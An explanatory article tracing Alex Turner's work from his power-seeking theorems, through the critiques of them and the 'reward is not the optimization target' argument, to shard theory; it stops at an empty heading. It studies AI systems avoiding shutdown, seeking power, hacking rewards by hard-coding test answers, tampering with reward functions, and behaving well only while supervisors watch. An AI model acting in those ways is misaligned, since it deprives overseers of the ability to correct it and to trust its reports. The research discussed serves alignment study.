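# Alex Turner's move from power-seeking theorems to shard theory and activation steering

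## The power-seeking theorems, 2019 to 2022

Alex Turner is an AI alignment researcher. As a doctoral student at Oregon State University, he proved theorems about when ideal decision-makers tend to gain and keep power. In 2022 he concluded that he could learn little from these theorems about the AI systems that people actually train. He turned first to shard theory, an account of how training shapes an agent's motives, and then to experiments on the inner workings of neural networks.

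The theorems use the mathematics of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) summarizes the standard set-up, in which the agent acts and observes in cycles, occasionally receives a numerical reward, and aims to collect as much reward as possible. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. In a fully observable MDP, the agent sees the whole state. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy outperforms on that reward function. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future reward counts. Reward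 t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now.

Instrumental convergence is an older and looser idea. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to take certain steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these steps would help with a wide range of final goals. Sceptics suspected that people who worried about this were merely attributing human drives to machines.

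Turner came to study power-seeking through his 2019 work on attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of randomly generated goals. In small test worlds, the penalty kept agents from doing irreversible damage, such as shoving a box into a corner, although nobody had specified that boxes mattered. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he recalled that he had no formal explanation for this. He began working through simple MDPs to find one, and saw that the same mathematics applied to instrumental convergence. He also wondered why a slightly wrong objective could lead to fatal results rather than slightly wrong ones, and power-seeking seemed to him a large part of the reason.

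### POWER and a worked example

A first version of the resulting paper appeared in December 2019, and the finished one at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it for each state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R collects from s onwards, and E is the average over reward functions R drawn from some chosen distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The discount weights on later steps add up to γ/(1−γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The factor (1−γ)/γ divides by that sum, which keeps the result finite and turns the total into a reward per step.

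In a simple example, an agent has two actions at its start state. One leads to A, where the agent is off forever. The other leads to B, from which it can move to any of three other states and stay there forever. The rewards of the four final states are independent and uniform on 0 to 1. At A, the agent receives R(A) at every later step, so POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. At B, the agent can choose the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. Neither figure depends on γ.

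If the agent maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited future, the reward it collects on the way does not affect the average, and only the final state matters. Each of the four final states is equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes to B for 3/4 of reward functions. This share equals the POWER of B by coincidence, because the distribution is uniform. If every reward is squared, POWER becomes 1/3 at A and 3/5 at B, but the agent still goes to B for 3/4 of reward functions.

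The share is so stable because of a symmetry. Any four distinct rewards, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the final states in 24 different orders. The agent chooses A only when A gets the 10, which happens in 6 of them; the other 18 favour B. Swapping A's reward with that of one particular state beyond B turns any order that favours A into one that favours B. Different orders remain different after the swap, so each order that favours A is paired with its own order that favours B, and B is always favoured by at least as many orders as A.

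Turner and colleagues call the set of all such reshufflings of a reward function its orbit. They extend the idea to probability distributions over reward functions, treating a single known reward function as a special case.

### What the 2021 paper proves

Stating the main results of Turner and colleagues exactly requires some vocabulary. "X ≥most Y" means that, in the orbit of every distribution considered, at least as many members make X greater than Y as make Y greater than X. An option is the discounted record of how often a policy visits each state, and it is non-dominated if some reward function and discount rate make it strictly the best. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. A long-run outcome is the share of time that a policy spends in each state over an unlimited future.

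- Proposition 6.6: if the options at s contain a copy of the non-dominated options at s′, then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.
- Proposition 6.9: suppose that the options after action a in state s contain a copy of the options after action a′. If the agent cannot return to s after a′, the expected POWER after a is ≥most the expected POWER after a′. If the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions, or an equivalent one, in s, then the probability that a is optimal is ≥most the probability that a′ is. Both parts hold for every γ from 0 to 1.
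- Proposition 6.12: if the long-run outcomes available from s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from s′, then POWER(s, 1) ≥most POWER(s′, 1).
- Theorem 6.13: let D and D′ be sets of long-run outcomes available from s. If D contains a copy of D′, and the outcomes in D and D′ share no states with any other non-dominated outcome, then the probability that D holds an outcome with the highest average reward is ≥most the same probability for D′.
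- Corollary 6.14: if the agent can reach at least two states in which it can stay for ever, then ending up in some long-run outcome other than a given one of them is ≥most as likely to be optimal, for average reward, as ending up in that one.

The reverse inequality fails if the larger set also contains a non-dominated option outside the copy. In the discounted results, this applies when 0 < γ < 1. In the corollary, the reverse inequality also fails if there is a third such state.

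Theorem 6.13 applies to the worked example, but the optimality half of Proposition 6.9 does not, because the route to the three further states passes through B and the route to A has no matching intermediate state. An agent with γ near 0 compares only R(A) with R(B), and if both rewards come from the same distribution, it is equally likely to prefer either. The tendency in this example therefore appears only when the agent looks far ahead.

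The corollary applies to shutdown because models of a task often represent it as a terminal state, from which the agent can reach nothing else. Policies that tend to end up elsewhere must therefore avoid entering it. The paper illustrates this with Pac-Man, using the game's rules but not its score. When a ghost is on the left, going left leads to one game-over screen, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes open, so most reward functions favour survival.

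The action that leads to more POWER can still be less likely to be optimal. An appendix to the paper describes an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of a traveller with a device that can teleport them to every place on Earth except one. Upgrading the device to reach the last place would add a little power, but for most destinations it would waste time. When Turner rewrote his original 2019 blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he conceded in *2019 Review Rewrite* that the link between power and optimality "just isn't true in general" and gave sufficient conditions instead. He later called the original post "practically irrelevant to alignment".

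### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

No trained system of any complexity acts optimally, so a theory of optimal policies doesn't cover such systems. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. (Turner's thesis of the same year, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains both papers.) The paper considers any procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and selects outcomes with some probability. A and B now stand for two sets of outcomes, and the procedure is retargetable from A to B if permuting the parameter can turn a preference for A into a preference for B.

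The quantitative version requires n permutations for each θ. Each must turn every member of θ's orbit that favours A into one that favours B. The permuted parameters must stay within the set of permitted parameters, and two different permutations must never produce the same result. By Theorem 3.6, every orbit then contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B over A as favour A over B. In the worked example, the off state can trade rewards with any of three others, so n = 3, and the counts of 18 and 6 meet the bound exactly.

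This argument does not depend on the agent maximizing. An agent that always sought the worst final state would also go to B in 18 of the 24 orders, and one that picked a final state at random would go to B three times in four. The theorem does not cover a procedure that chooses A regardless of its parameter.

For a learning algorithm the question is harder, since nobody can compute what it will learn under every reward function. Turner and Tadepalli consider it using Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Suppose the designer rewards the agent at the end of an episode for the items it carries, with one weight for each kind of item. DQN, a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any choice of weights, so it is not retargetable away from that room.

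An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can also reach a sword. In the first room, the agent can end the episode with a key or with nothing. If every item has a different positive weight and training produces an agent that stays in that room, the key must have more weight than the sword. Swapping those two weights makes training produce an agent that leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm built for such games, to be even more retargetable because it can discover and return to more of the level.

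They also suggest that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable, since an algorithm is useful largely because it can train agents for many different tasks. Power-seeking tendencies would then strengthen as algorithms improve. This part is conjecture, and the positive half of the example concerns a hypothetical algorithm. The survival result also requires the procedure to be retargetable over final outcomes rather than single moves. The game offers five opening moves, so a procedure that is retargetable over single moves will tend to avoid climbing down the ladder because there are four alternatives, even if climbing down is the only way to survive.

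### Where the theorems stop

Turner and colleagues close the 2021 paper by cautioning that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". They note that most real tasks are only partially observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. The 2022 paper deals with non-optimal policies, but it leaves open how to apply its theorem to some partially observable processes, such as those with infinitely many states.

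The symmetry conditions are also strict. On AXRP, Turner described the condition in Proposition 6.9 as "a pretty delicate graphical requirement", because one part of the environment must fit exactly inside another. Randomness can break the fit even for the long-run results. If Pac-Man's ghosts moved at random, no policy could be certain of reaching any particular later screen, so no outcome available after avoiding the ghost would be as certain as the immediate game-over screen. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that if every game ends on the same screen, agents that maximize average reward need not tend to stay alive. Turner agreed that such agents are then a poor model of what a capable system would do, and suggested studying discount rates close to 1 instead. He suspected that near-symmetry would support a slightly weaker conclusion, but had not proved it.

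Both Pac-Man cases depend on what counts as a separate state. A commenter called ofer generalized this into an objection, which Turner quotes in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. Suppose a student records every action in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. Different histories then never lead to the same state, so the diagram of states becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere, and all states have the same POWER.

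Turner replies, in a piece that also appears on his own site as *MDPs are not subjective*, that the modeller can't freely choose the MDP, because the task's dynamics and the way the system encodes its observations and actions determine it. The claim that the ghost's game-over screen is actually five googolplex states is therefore a testable claim about the encoding, and it is false. If it were true, optimal policies would tend to lead to immediate death.

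The reply removes the arbitrariness, but it also means that the theorems predict nothing until one knows the encoding. For example, if a chatbot's state is simply the text so far, the conversation never ends, and nothing can stop the chatbot from writing, then every state has as many continuations as every other. No branch is larger than another, so the tendency to seek power disappears, however capable the chatbot is. The tendency can return once the formal model includes something that shuts the chatbot down or narrows what it can do.

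### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University accepts the mathematics but disputes its use. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes two claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates. The first is that power would help to realize many goals. The second is that many agents will pursue power, which is harder to show because agents have several goals at once. For example, Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank. An argument for existential risk must also show that many agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

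The theorems concern only keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The step from there to hoarding resources at the expense of others is explicitly a conjecture in the 2021 paper. POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and those could include saving the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

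Thorstad also objected in 2024 that the models treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity, yet describe them with simple reinforcement learning. He complained that the models assume almost nothing about the agents' designers or the agents' moral understanding and motivation, and that some of the threats they identify might have easy technical fixes.

Thorstad returned to the subject in June 2026 with two sharper arguments in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026). He imagines replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. In the worked example, replacing A with four restful final states would be enough, because the best of the seven final states would be one of those four with probability 4/7. Defenders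 can accept this, but then the danger has an easy remedy. Or they can answer that a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states alike, but then counting states does not show what agents want. Turner's position on the five googolplex screens commits him to the first answer for an optimal agent whose reward function could be anything. For the goals of a real system, the second answer seems more plausible, and it is more damaging to the defenders' case because it means that the counts are not probabilities.

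Thorstad's remaining argument is that the counts matter little, because an agent acts on the values it has, even if most permutations of those values would lead it to act differently. For example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Those values can be swapped, but it does not follow that he could easily have held the swapped ones. Adding blackmail and murder to the list multiplies the bad permutations without making him any more likely to hold one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this in the 2021 paper. They note that counting the members of an orbit gives each the same weight, although some are more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that avoiding the bad members may be hard, but they do not prove it.

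The best formal reply adds training to the model. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals for which the agent's actions in training were optimal. Such goals can still differ about everything outside training. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both consistent with the agent's training. When researchers moved the coin, agents trained this way ran past it.

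Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state with a shutdown action. Shutdown gives its reward once, whereas the agent can visit certain other states repeatedly. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any of those states. Swapping its reward with that of one of them makes avoiding shutdown optimal. The swap changes rewards only in states the agent never saw in training, so the new goal fits the training record equally well. With n such states, at least n/(n+1) of the goals that make one choice better than the other favor avoiding shutdown. That is three in four when n is 3, and 99 in 100 when n is 99.

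This answers the charge that the theorems ignore training, but only under strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must learn a goal, as if drawn uniformly at random from the goals that fit its training. The discount rate must be high, and from the new state the agent must be unable to reach any state it met in training. Thorstad would object to the uniform draw, since he denies that a system trained on most of human knowledge generalizes so blindly. But his evidence is weaker than his argument. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused with sound moral reasons. Its answer is evidence that a model can recognize a wrong, but Thorstad's own 2024 paper distinguishes understanding morality from being moved by it.

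*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives an informal argument for why training might fail to remove bad goals. A policy with misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalize misconduct. It would therefore earn high reward, and training would reinforce the misaligned goals that produced the good behaviour. If that is right, choosing a good reward function does not guarantee that the policy learns a good goal, and designers' good intentions matter less than Thorstad supposes.

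*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence contains some truth but has little predictive use in many situations, because an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power. Prediction becomes easier where an agent could acquire absolute or nearly absolute power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses the 2021 theorem as a result about most reward functions under symmetry assumptions, and leaves open the empirical question of whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

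## "Reward is not the optimization target" and Turner's doubts about his theorems

Turner's theorems concern the policies that would score best on a reward function. In July 2022 he published an essay arguing that reinforcement learning does not, in general, produce agents that want reward. If so, he could infer much less about trained agents from the theorems than he had thought. He credited the idea to many conversations with Quintin Pope, with whom he was also developing shard theory.

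Turner was arguing against the common expectation that reinforcement learning would produce capable agents that aim to maximize reward. This expectation echoed a standard textbook, which defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner later recalled that in 2022 prominent thinkers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, were forecasting disaster based on this expectation.

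Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. An example is a person who would rather have the brain's reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. The definition is based on the agent's choices and does not require it to represent reward explicitly.

Turner makes three main claims: nothing in the definition of reward makes it what a trained agent wants, reward functions do not represent goals in realistic settings, and agents trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily seek reward. Only the third is a forecast that an experiment could refute. The first two concern what reward is, and Turner holds that they would be true even if the forecast were wrong.

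### What a reward does to a policy

The argument starts from the way training uses the reward. Policy-gradient methods adjust a neural network's weights to make rewarded actions more likely. In the simplest version, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, each update is

θ ← θ + α·R·∇log π(a|s)

Here θ is the weights, π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and R is the reward that followed. The learning rate α sets the step size, and the gradient ∇log π(a|s) is the direction to move the weights to make action a more likely.

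Suppose a policy has only two weights, the scores (logits) for two actions. It converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. If the policy picks the left action, the gradient is +1/2 on the left score and −1/2 on the right. With α = 1 and a reward of 1, the scores become 1/2 and −1/2, and the probability of going left rises to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. A reward of 2 moves the scores to 1 and −1 and the probability to 88%. A reward of 0 changes nothing, and a reward of −1 lowers the probability to 27%.

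The reward scales the update, so a reward of 2 at α = 1 has the same effect as a reward of 1 at α = 2. Turner therefore describes reward as often just a multiplier on the learning rate. Nothing in the update gives the network the goal of getting reward, and in this example the network never receives the reward as an input.

The number also doesn't measure how good the action was. If both actions always earn 1, neither is better, but the first update still raises the probability of whichever action the policy happened to pick from 50% to 73%. Practical algorithms usually subtract an expected reward first, which would leave both actions at 50% here.

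A large network makes decisions through many intermediate computations, and what an update strengthens depends on which of them already exist. Turner gives the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, and the brain makes the thoughts that led to it more likely in similar situations, perhaps that the shop is nearby or that the friends are good company. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have grown stronger, and enough such episodes could produce a reward optimizer. But Turner argues that reward does not automatically create such thoughts.

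He makes the same argument about a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot eventually learns that the button causes the updates. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, since training has strengthened its trash-related computations but none that aim at reward. Pressing the button would also make the robot care about button-pressing, which a robot that wants the trash put away has reason to avoid. Pope remarked that the robot might still want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values, but he counted this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

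Some reinforcement-learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find an optimal policy. Turner argues that this does not refute his view, because real agents do not explore as thoroughly as the proofs require. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. If the proofs applied to people, he says, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would compel them to travel there and take it.

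Another objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing humans who pursue it above all else. Selection for reward also favours whatever reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward.

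Turner did not rule out reward-seeking. Some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expected intelligent trained agents to have a weaker, secondary interest in it. He advised asking what kind of thinking a reward scheme develops in an agent, instead of looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize.

### From the essay to talk of retraction

None of this affects the proofs of the 2021 theorems, which show what would be optimal under most reward functions. But using the theorems to predict a trained agent's behaviour requires assuming that the agent will act to maximize its reward function, or will at least learn a goal that plays the same role. The update rule guarantees neither. For example, an agent might be able to either switch itself off or move to one of three other states, only one of which gives any reward. The optimal policy moves to the rewarded state. But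 if the agent never reaches that state during training, R is 0 in every update, the weights never change, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on its initial weights.

Trained agents may still seek power. A robot that wants the trash put away also does better if it stays switched on. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about decision-makers that care about outcomes, such as how many diamonds a plan would produce. But the theorems don't show which outcomes, if any, training will make an agent care about.

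Before Turner changed his mind, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued to him in an online exchange that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Ngo gave the example of an optimal human, who would have the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproduction and would probably be born knowing enormous amounts. He said that imagining such a person doesn't help predict what real people do. Turner answered that an optimal agent is like a physicist's spherical cow, a simplification that you add realistic details to later.

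Ngo replied that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon. He compared an optimal policy in a small table of states to a cheat sheet, which resembles skill only in very simple cases. Turner then sketched a version of the theory for any learning algorithm, optimal or not. Ngo still doubted it, because an agent pursues the goals it has learned, and these may look nothing like a typical reward function. For example, networks might easily learn to follow rules but have great difficulty learning to plan for outcomes.

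Turner later added a note to the exchange conceding that he had been "very wrong to disagree" and that the error "made my work way less impactful". He now thought the theorems were interesting as results about utility functions that an agent uses internally to plan, but not as results about optimal policies for a reward function.

Turner publicly expressed his regret in 2023, when Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the theorems to trained agents. He objected to their premise that an agent learns a goal at random from those that fit its training. Most such goals are arbitrary outside the training situations, so the premise predicts almost nothing specific about what the agent does there. He expected agents to pursue things that had accompanied reward in the past. He added that he regretted each of the thousands of hours he had spent on power-seeking research, and sometimes fantasized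 about retracting one or both papers.

Krakovna replied that one can predict power-seeking without predicting the exact goal, and that the motives Turner had in mind would probably favour power too. Daniel Filan pointed out that an agent can behave as if it were maximizing some function without representing that function internally. Turner answered that one can fit a reward function to almost any behaviour afterwards, but that this doesn't help to predict the behaviour. Krakovna may still be right about power, but her argument then depends on which motives agents actually acquire, and counting possible goals cannot establish that.

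In May 2023, Turner put a warning at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called its picture of reward functions "cripplingly unrealistic" and said he expected it to harm the intuitions of readers who had not absorbed his 2022 essay. In a footnote added to the paper itself, Turner and colleagues state that they assume reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. They say this is roughly true for chess with a reward only for victory, but acknowledge that it is sometimes false.

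When Turner looked back on the work again in October 2024, he was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis but felt that the papers tacitly treated reward as the agent's goal. He did not retract the 2021 paper, but he wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting it so that it would stop misleading people into thinking that optimal policies are "practically relevant for forecasting power-seeking behavior" from training.

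He prefers his 2022 paper with Tadepalli, whose results don't require optimality, only that changing a parameter can redirect a decision procedure. He thinks the mistake about reward is less severe there, partly because he edited the paper after noticing the mistake, and that the paper "actually has a shot" at applying to realistic agents. This seems fair, because retargetability is a property of the whole training process, so the resulting agent need not want reward. But someone still has to show that a real training process is retargetable.

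### Whose target?

Several readers accepted the mechanism but thought Turner had overstated its consequences. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, should then favour reward-seeking over time.

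For example, suppose a grader marks 5 correct answers in 100 as wrong and would accept a particular wrong answer in each case. A policy that aims at the truth earns 95 rewards, while one that aims at the grader's verdict earns 100. Another commenter replied that real agents do not explore every possibility. Christiano answered that incomplete exploration would not plausibly lead a policy to learn the task instead of the reward unless the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". The commenter then suggested that an agent might become attached to the task early on, while it still matched the reward, and later protect that attachment. Christiano's point is still a serious difficulty for Turner's forecast because real graders make mistakes, though it is weaker if the policy never discovers those mistakes during training.

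Other commenters complained about the title. They distinguished the target of the training algorithm, which searches for policies that earn high reward, from the target of the policy it finds. Similarly, a biologist can reasonably describe evolution as optimizing for genetic fitness, even though people do not generally aim at it. On this view, textbooks that describe reinforcement learning as reward maximization are correct about the algorithm. Turner conceded that he had been uncharitable in reading one paper that used this description, but he maintained that few people had fully absorbed the difference and that some who called it obvious had not.

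A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how training can produce agents with goals of their own, thought the paper already contained Turner's basic point. Turner replied, in effect, that his claim goes further. The older argument was that an agent may end up with a goal other than its reward function, whereas Turner denies that a reward function is a kind of goal at all.

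Another commenter recalled that researchers had been explaining policy gradients in terms of reinforcement since at least 2016. He thought their mistake was confusing a policy that training has optimized for something with a policy that is optimal for it. He also warned that someone who sees only rewarded actions becoming more likely may make the opposite mistake and conclude that training can never produce an agent that plans and optimizes.

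In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the world to plan ahead. He had already accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that searches over all possible plans, would maximize reward.

The writer Gwern argued in 2024 that these exceptions include the systems that matter most. He cited AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with a search of possible moves. The network may overvalue captured pieces, but with enough search the program corrects the error and plays for the reward, which depends only on winning. Go programs of this kind gave up territory when ahead, because a safe narrow win counted as much as a large one.

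Turner replied that such a program might still care about winning, or something else that had correlated with reward, rather than the reward signal itself. He would accept Gwern's description if most of the program's optimization came from searching directly on that signal, but he did not think it did. Gwern is right that search can remove a preference for capturing pieces. But AlphaZero is a poor test of Turner's definition because winning and receiving the reward are the same event in its model of the game, so it never has to choose between them.

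Gwern also argued that simple trial-and-error learning can create systems that plan. Evolution did so when it produced brains, and he thought language models likewise learn new tasks from the text they are given, without any change to their weights. If he is right, Turner's restriction to model-free training does not exclude agents that search for reward, since model-free training could produce them.

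### Reward hacking and two predictions

By 2025, people were asking Turner whether language models' behavior had proved him wrong. The models often hacked their rewards, for instance by writing the expected test answers into a program instead of making it work. Turner drafted a post admitting that part of his forecast had failed, but then decided that the term "reward hacking" had misled him, and published a different essay that year.

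A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues had used the term for two behaviours. In reward optimization, the system pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function so that it always returns the highest possible number. In specification gaming, the system scores well through an unintended solution. Turner maintains that hard-coding test answers is specification gaming and that his 2022 forecast did not cover it.

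Readers questioned how much the distinction matters. One cited a model that was supposed to speed up a program and instead overwrote the timer to return zero. Another considered the timer an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than part of it, but accepted that some cases would be borderline. A third noted that a deployed system usually has no reward signal to overwrite, so a model that games its task and one that pursues reward might be equally dangerous. Others answered that the difference affects which safeguards are worth building, and that future systems may keep learning from reward after deployment.

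Turner's own definition, which concerns what an agent chooses, makes the distinction harder to draw. A model that hard-codes test answers collects reward without doing the task. But if it cheats only when it can't do the task, it doesn't meet the definition, because it never gives up the task for reward.

He did withdraw one of his arguments. In 2022 he had reasoned that an agent would acquire other values before it learned what reward was, so reward-seeking would develop too late to become its main motive. That seemed plausible for people and for a robot trained from scratch, but a language model has read about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore have reward-seeking thoughts for training to strengthen. Turner had admitted in the original essay that he had not analysed this case.

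He therefore considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, and he gives two other reasons. Models may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always pursue reward, and may act it out once they see themselves as clever AIs. It also now seems easy to him to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* as evidence that models do not yet seek reward by themselves. In that study, Anthropic researchers tried to lead their model Claude in stages towards rewriting its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude modified the function in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that Claude had no strong urge to tamper, but weaker evidence about its motives in general, since a model could want reward and still miss the opportunity or expect to be caught. Turner acknowledges that nobody has experimental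 data on reward optimization without tampering. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

A paper he later co-wrote supports his account of what training strengthens. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (Turner's online name) had a model answer tasks under instructions that encouraged hacking. They discarded every answer in which the model hacked and trained it on the rest, with the instructions removed. The model then hacked more often than before, although they had never trained it on a successful hack.

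The reasoning that accompanied the honest answers may explain this. In an analysis added to *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. Training on correct outcomes can strengthen a questionable way of reaching them, much as the pizza example suggests. But the resulting model gamed its tests, so the experiment does not show whether any model optimizes for reward itself.

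Turner also made two falsifiable predictions. The main one is that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. To refute it, a published result would have to show a trained system that, when clearly forced to choose, picks extra reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The result would not count if instructions or examples had taught the system to maximize reward. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

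The other prediction, about the cause, fails only if the main one fails and there is also good evidence that the model was not imitating stories about AI. Researchers could get such evidence by reproducing the behaviour in a model that had never read about AI, by showing that the behaviour persists after they remove the model's stereotypes of misbehaving AIs, or by tracing it to reinforcement learning alone.

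Neither experiment described above resolves these predictions. Claude's eight cases are far below the 70% threshold, and the study with perfect labels did not offer its model a choice between the task and the reward. The condition about influencing the reward signal also makes the main prediction harder to refute than it would be under the 2022 definition alone. A model that reliably gave up tasks for reward would meet that definition, but it would count against the prediction only if it also influenced the signal or the people or programs assigning it.

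## Shard theory and Turner's reasons for turning to experiments

From February to December 2022, Turner worked on shard theory with Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University. The theory tries to explain what an agent ends up wanting if reward does not specify it. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. In *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) argued for the theory in twelve essays, including the one on reward.

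### How a shard forms

The theory starts with how people learn. Genes supply a fairly crude reward system that responds to things like sweetness or a smile. Most of the rest of the brain begins without detailed content and learns by predicting what it will sense next. Reward then strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, as in Turner's pizza example. Turner acknowledged that much of this picture came from Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain.

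*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner had become a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of telling your friend Bill a joke. When Bill smiles, the smile triggers reward, and your brain strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to see Bill and to tell the joke. After many such occasions, these thoughts form a friendship shard, which pushes you to spend time with Bill and help him.

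Most of those occasions happened while Bill was in front of you. When you see Bill, your situation resembles the ones that trained the shard, so the shard is more likely to become active. Turner uses this to explain why people tend to care more about those they can see.

Behaviour is the combined pull of whichever shards are active. Suppose Bill needs help moving house and you are tired. If Bill asks in person, the friendship shard might pull towards helping with a strength of 3, against 2 for staying at home, so you help. If Bill sends a text message, the friendship shard might pull with a strength of only 1, so you stay at home. No fixed value placed on Bill's welfare explains both choices. (These numbers are invented, and the theory offers no way to measure them.)

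Turner applies the same reasoning to someone about to see their mother again. To predict what they will do, he would ask how the last visit went, whether the person is shy and whether they will be tired, rather than work out the best action for some lifelong goal.

Turner and Pope say that shards do not have their own models of the world, and that most pursue goals only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does.

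### From people to AI

Shard theory separately claims that a trained AI network computes intermediate abstractions, such as whether a sentence is about cars, and that the influences on its decisions specialize according to these abstractions. For example, a network might learn to write more cheerfully whenever the subject is cars. On this view, the network's overall behaviour is the joint effect of many such influences.

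Either claim could be true without the other. In his AXRP interview with Pope (2023), Daniel Filan described shard theory as a perspective that focuses on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. The analogy makes people useful evidence, since they are the only known case of a learning process that produces human values. But a language model has no body or innate reward system, and it is trained on an enormous amount of text before it receives any rewards.

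If the claim about AI is right, it weakens a common reason for pessimism. Many arguments for catastrophe assume that a capable AI will maximize a single objective. A small error in that objective could then be fatal, because the AI would push the world to whatever extreme scores best. In an AI made of shards, several shards influence each decision. Turner concluded that the mix of shards need not be perfect, because stronger shards favouring human welfare would give that welfare more weight in the AI's decisions.

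He made a related argument about two children. One child's mother has taught it to care about working hard, while the other child cares about choosing plans that its mother would rate highly. Only the second child has a reason to look for plans that fool its mother. Turner inferred that designers should try to give an AI values of its own, because an AI that searches for highly rated plans needs a judge it cannot fool.

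Both arguments depend on the right shards activating when they are needed. An AI might give human welfare a lot of weight while talking to a person but almost none while running a power grid.

### Soares and the diamonds

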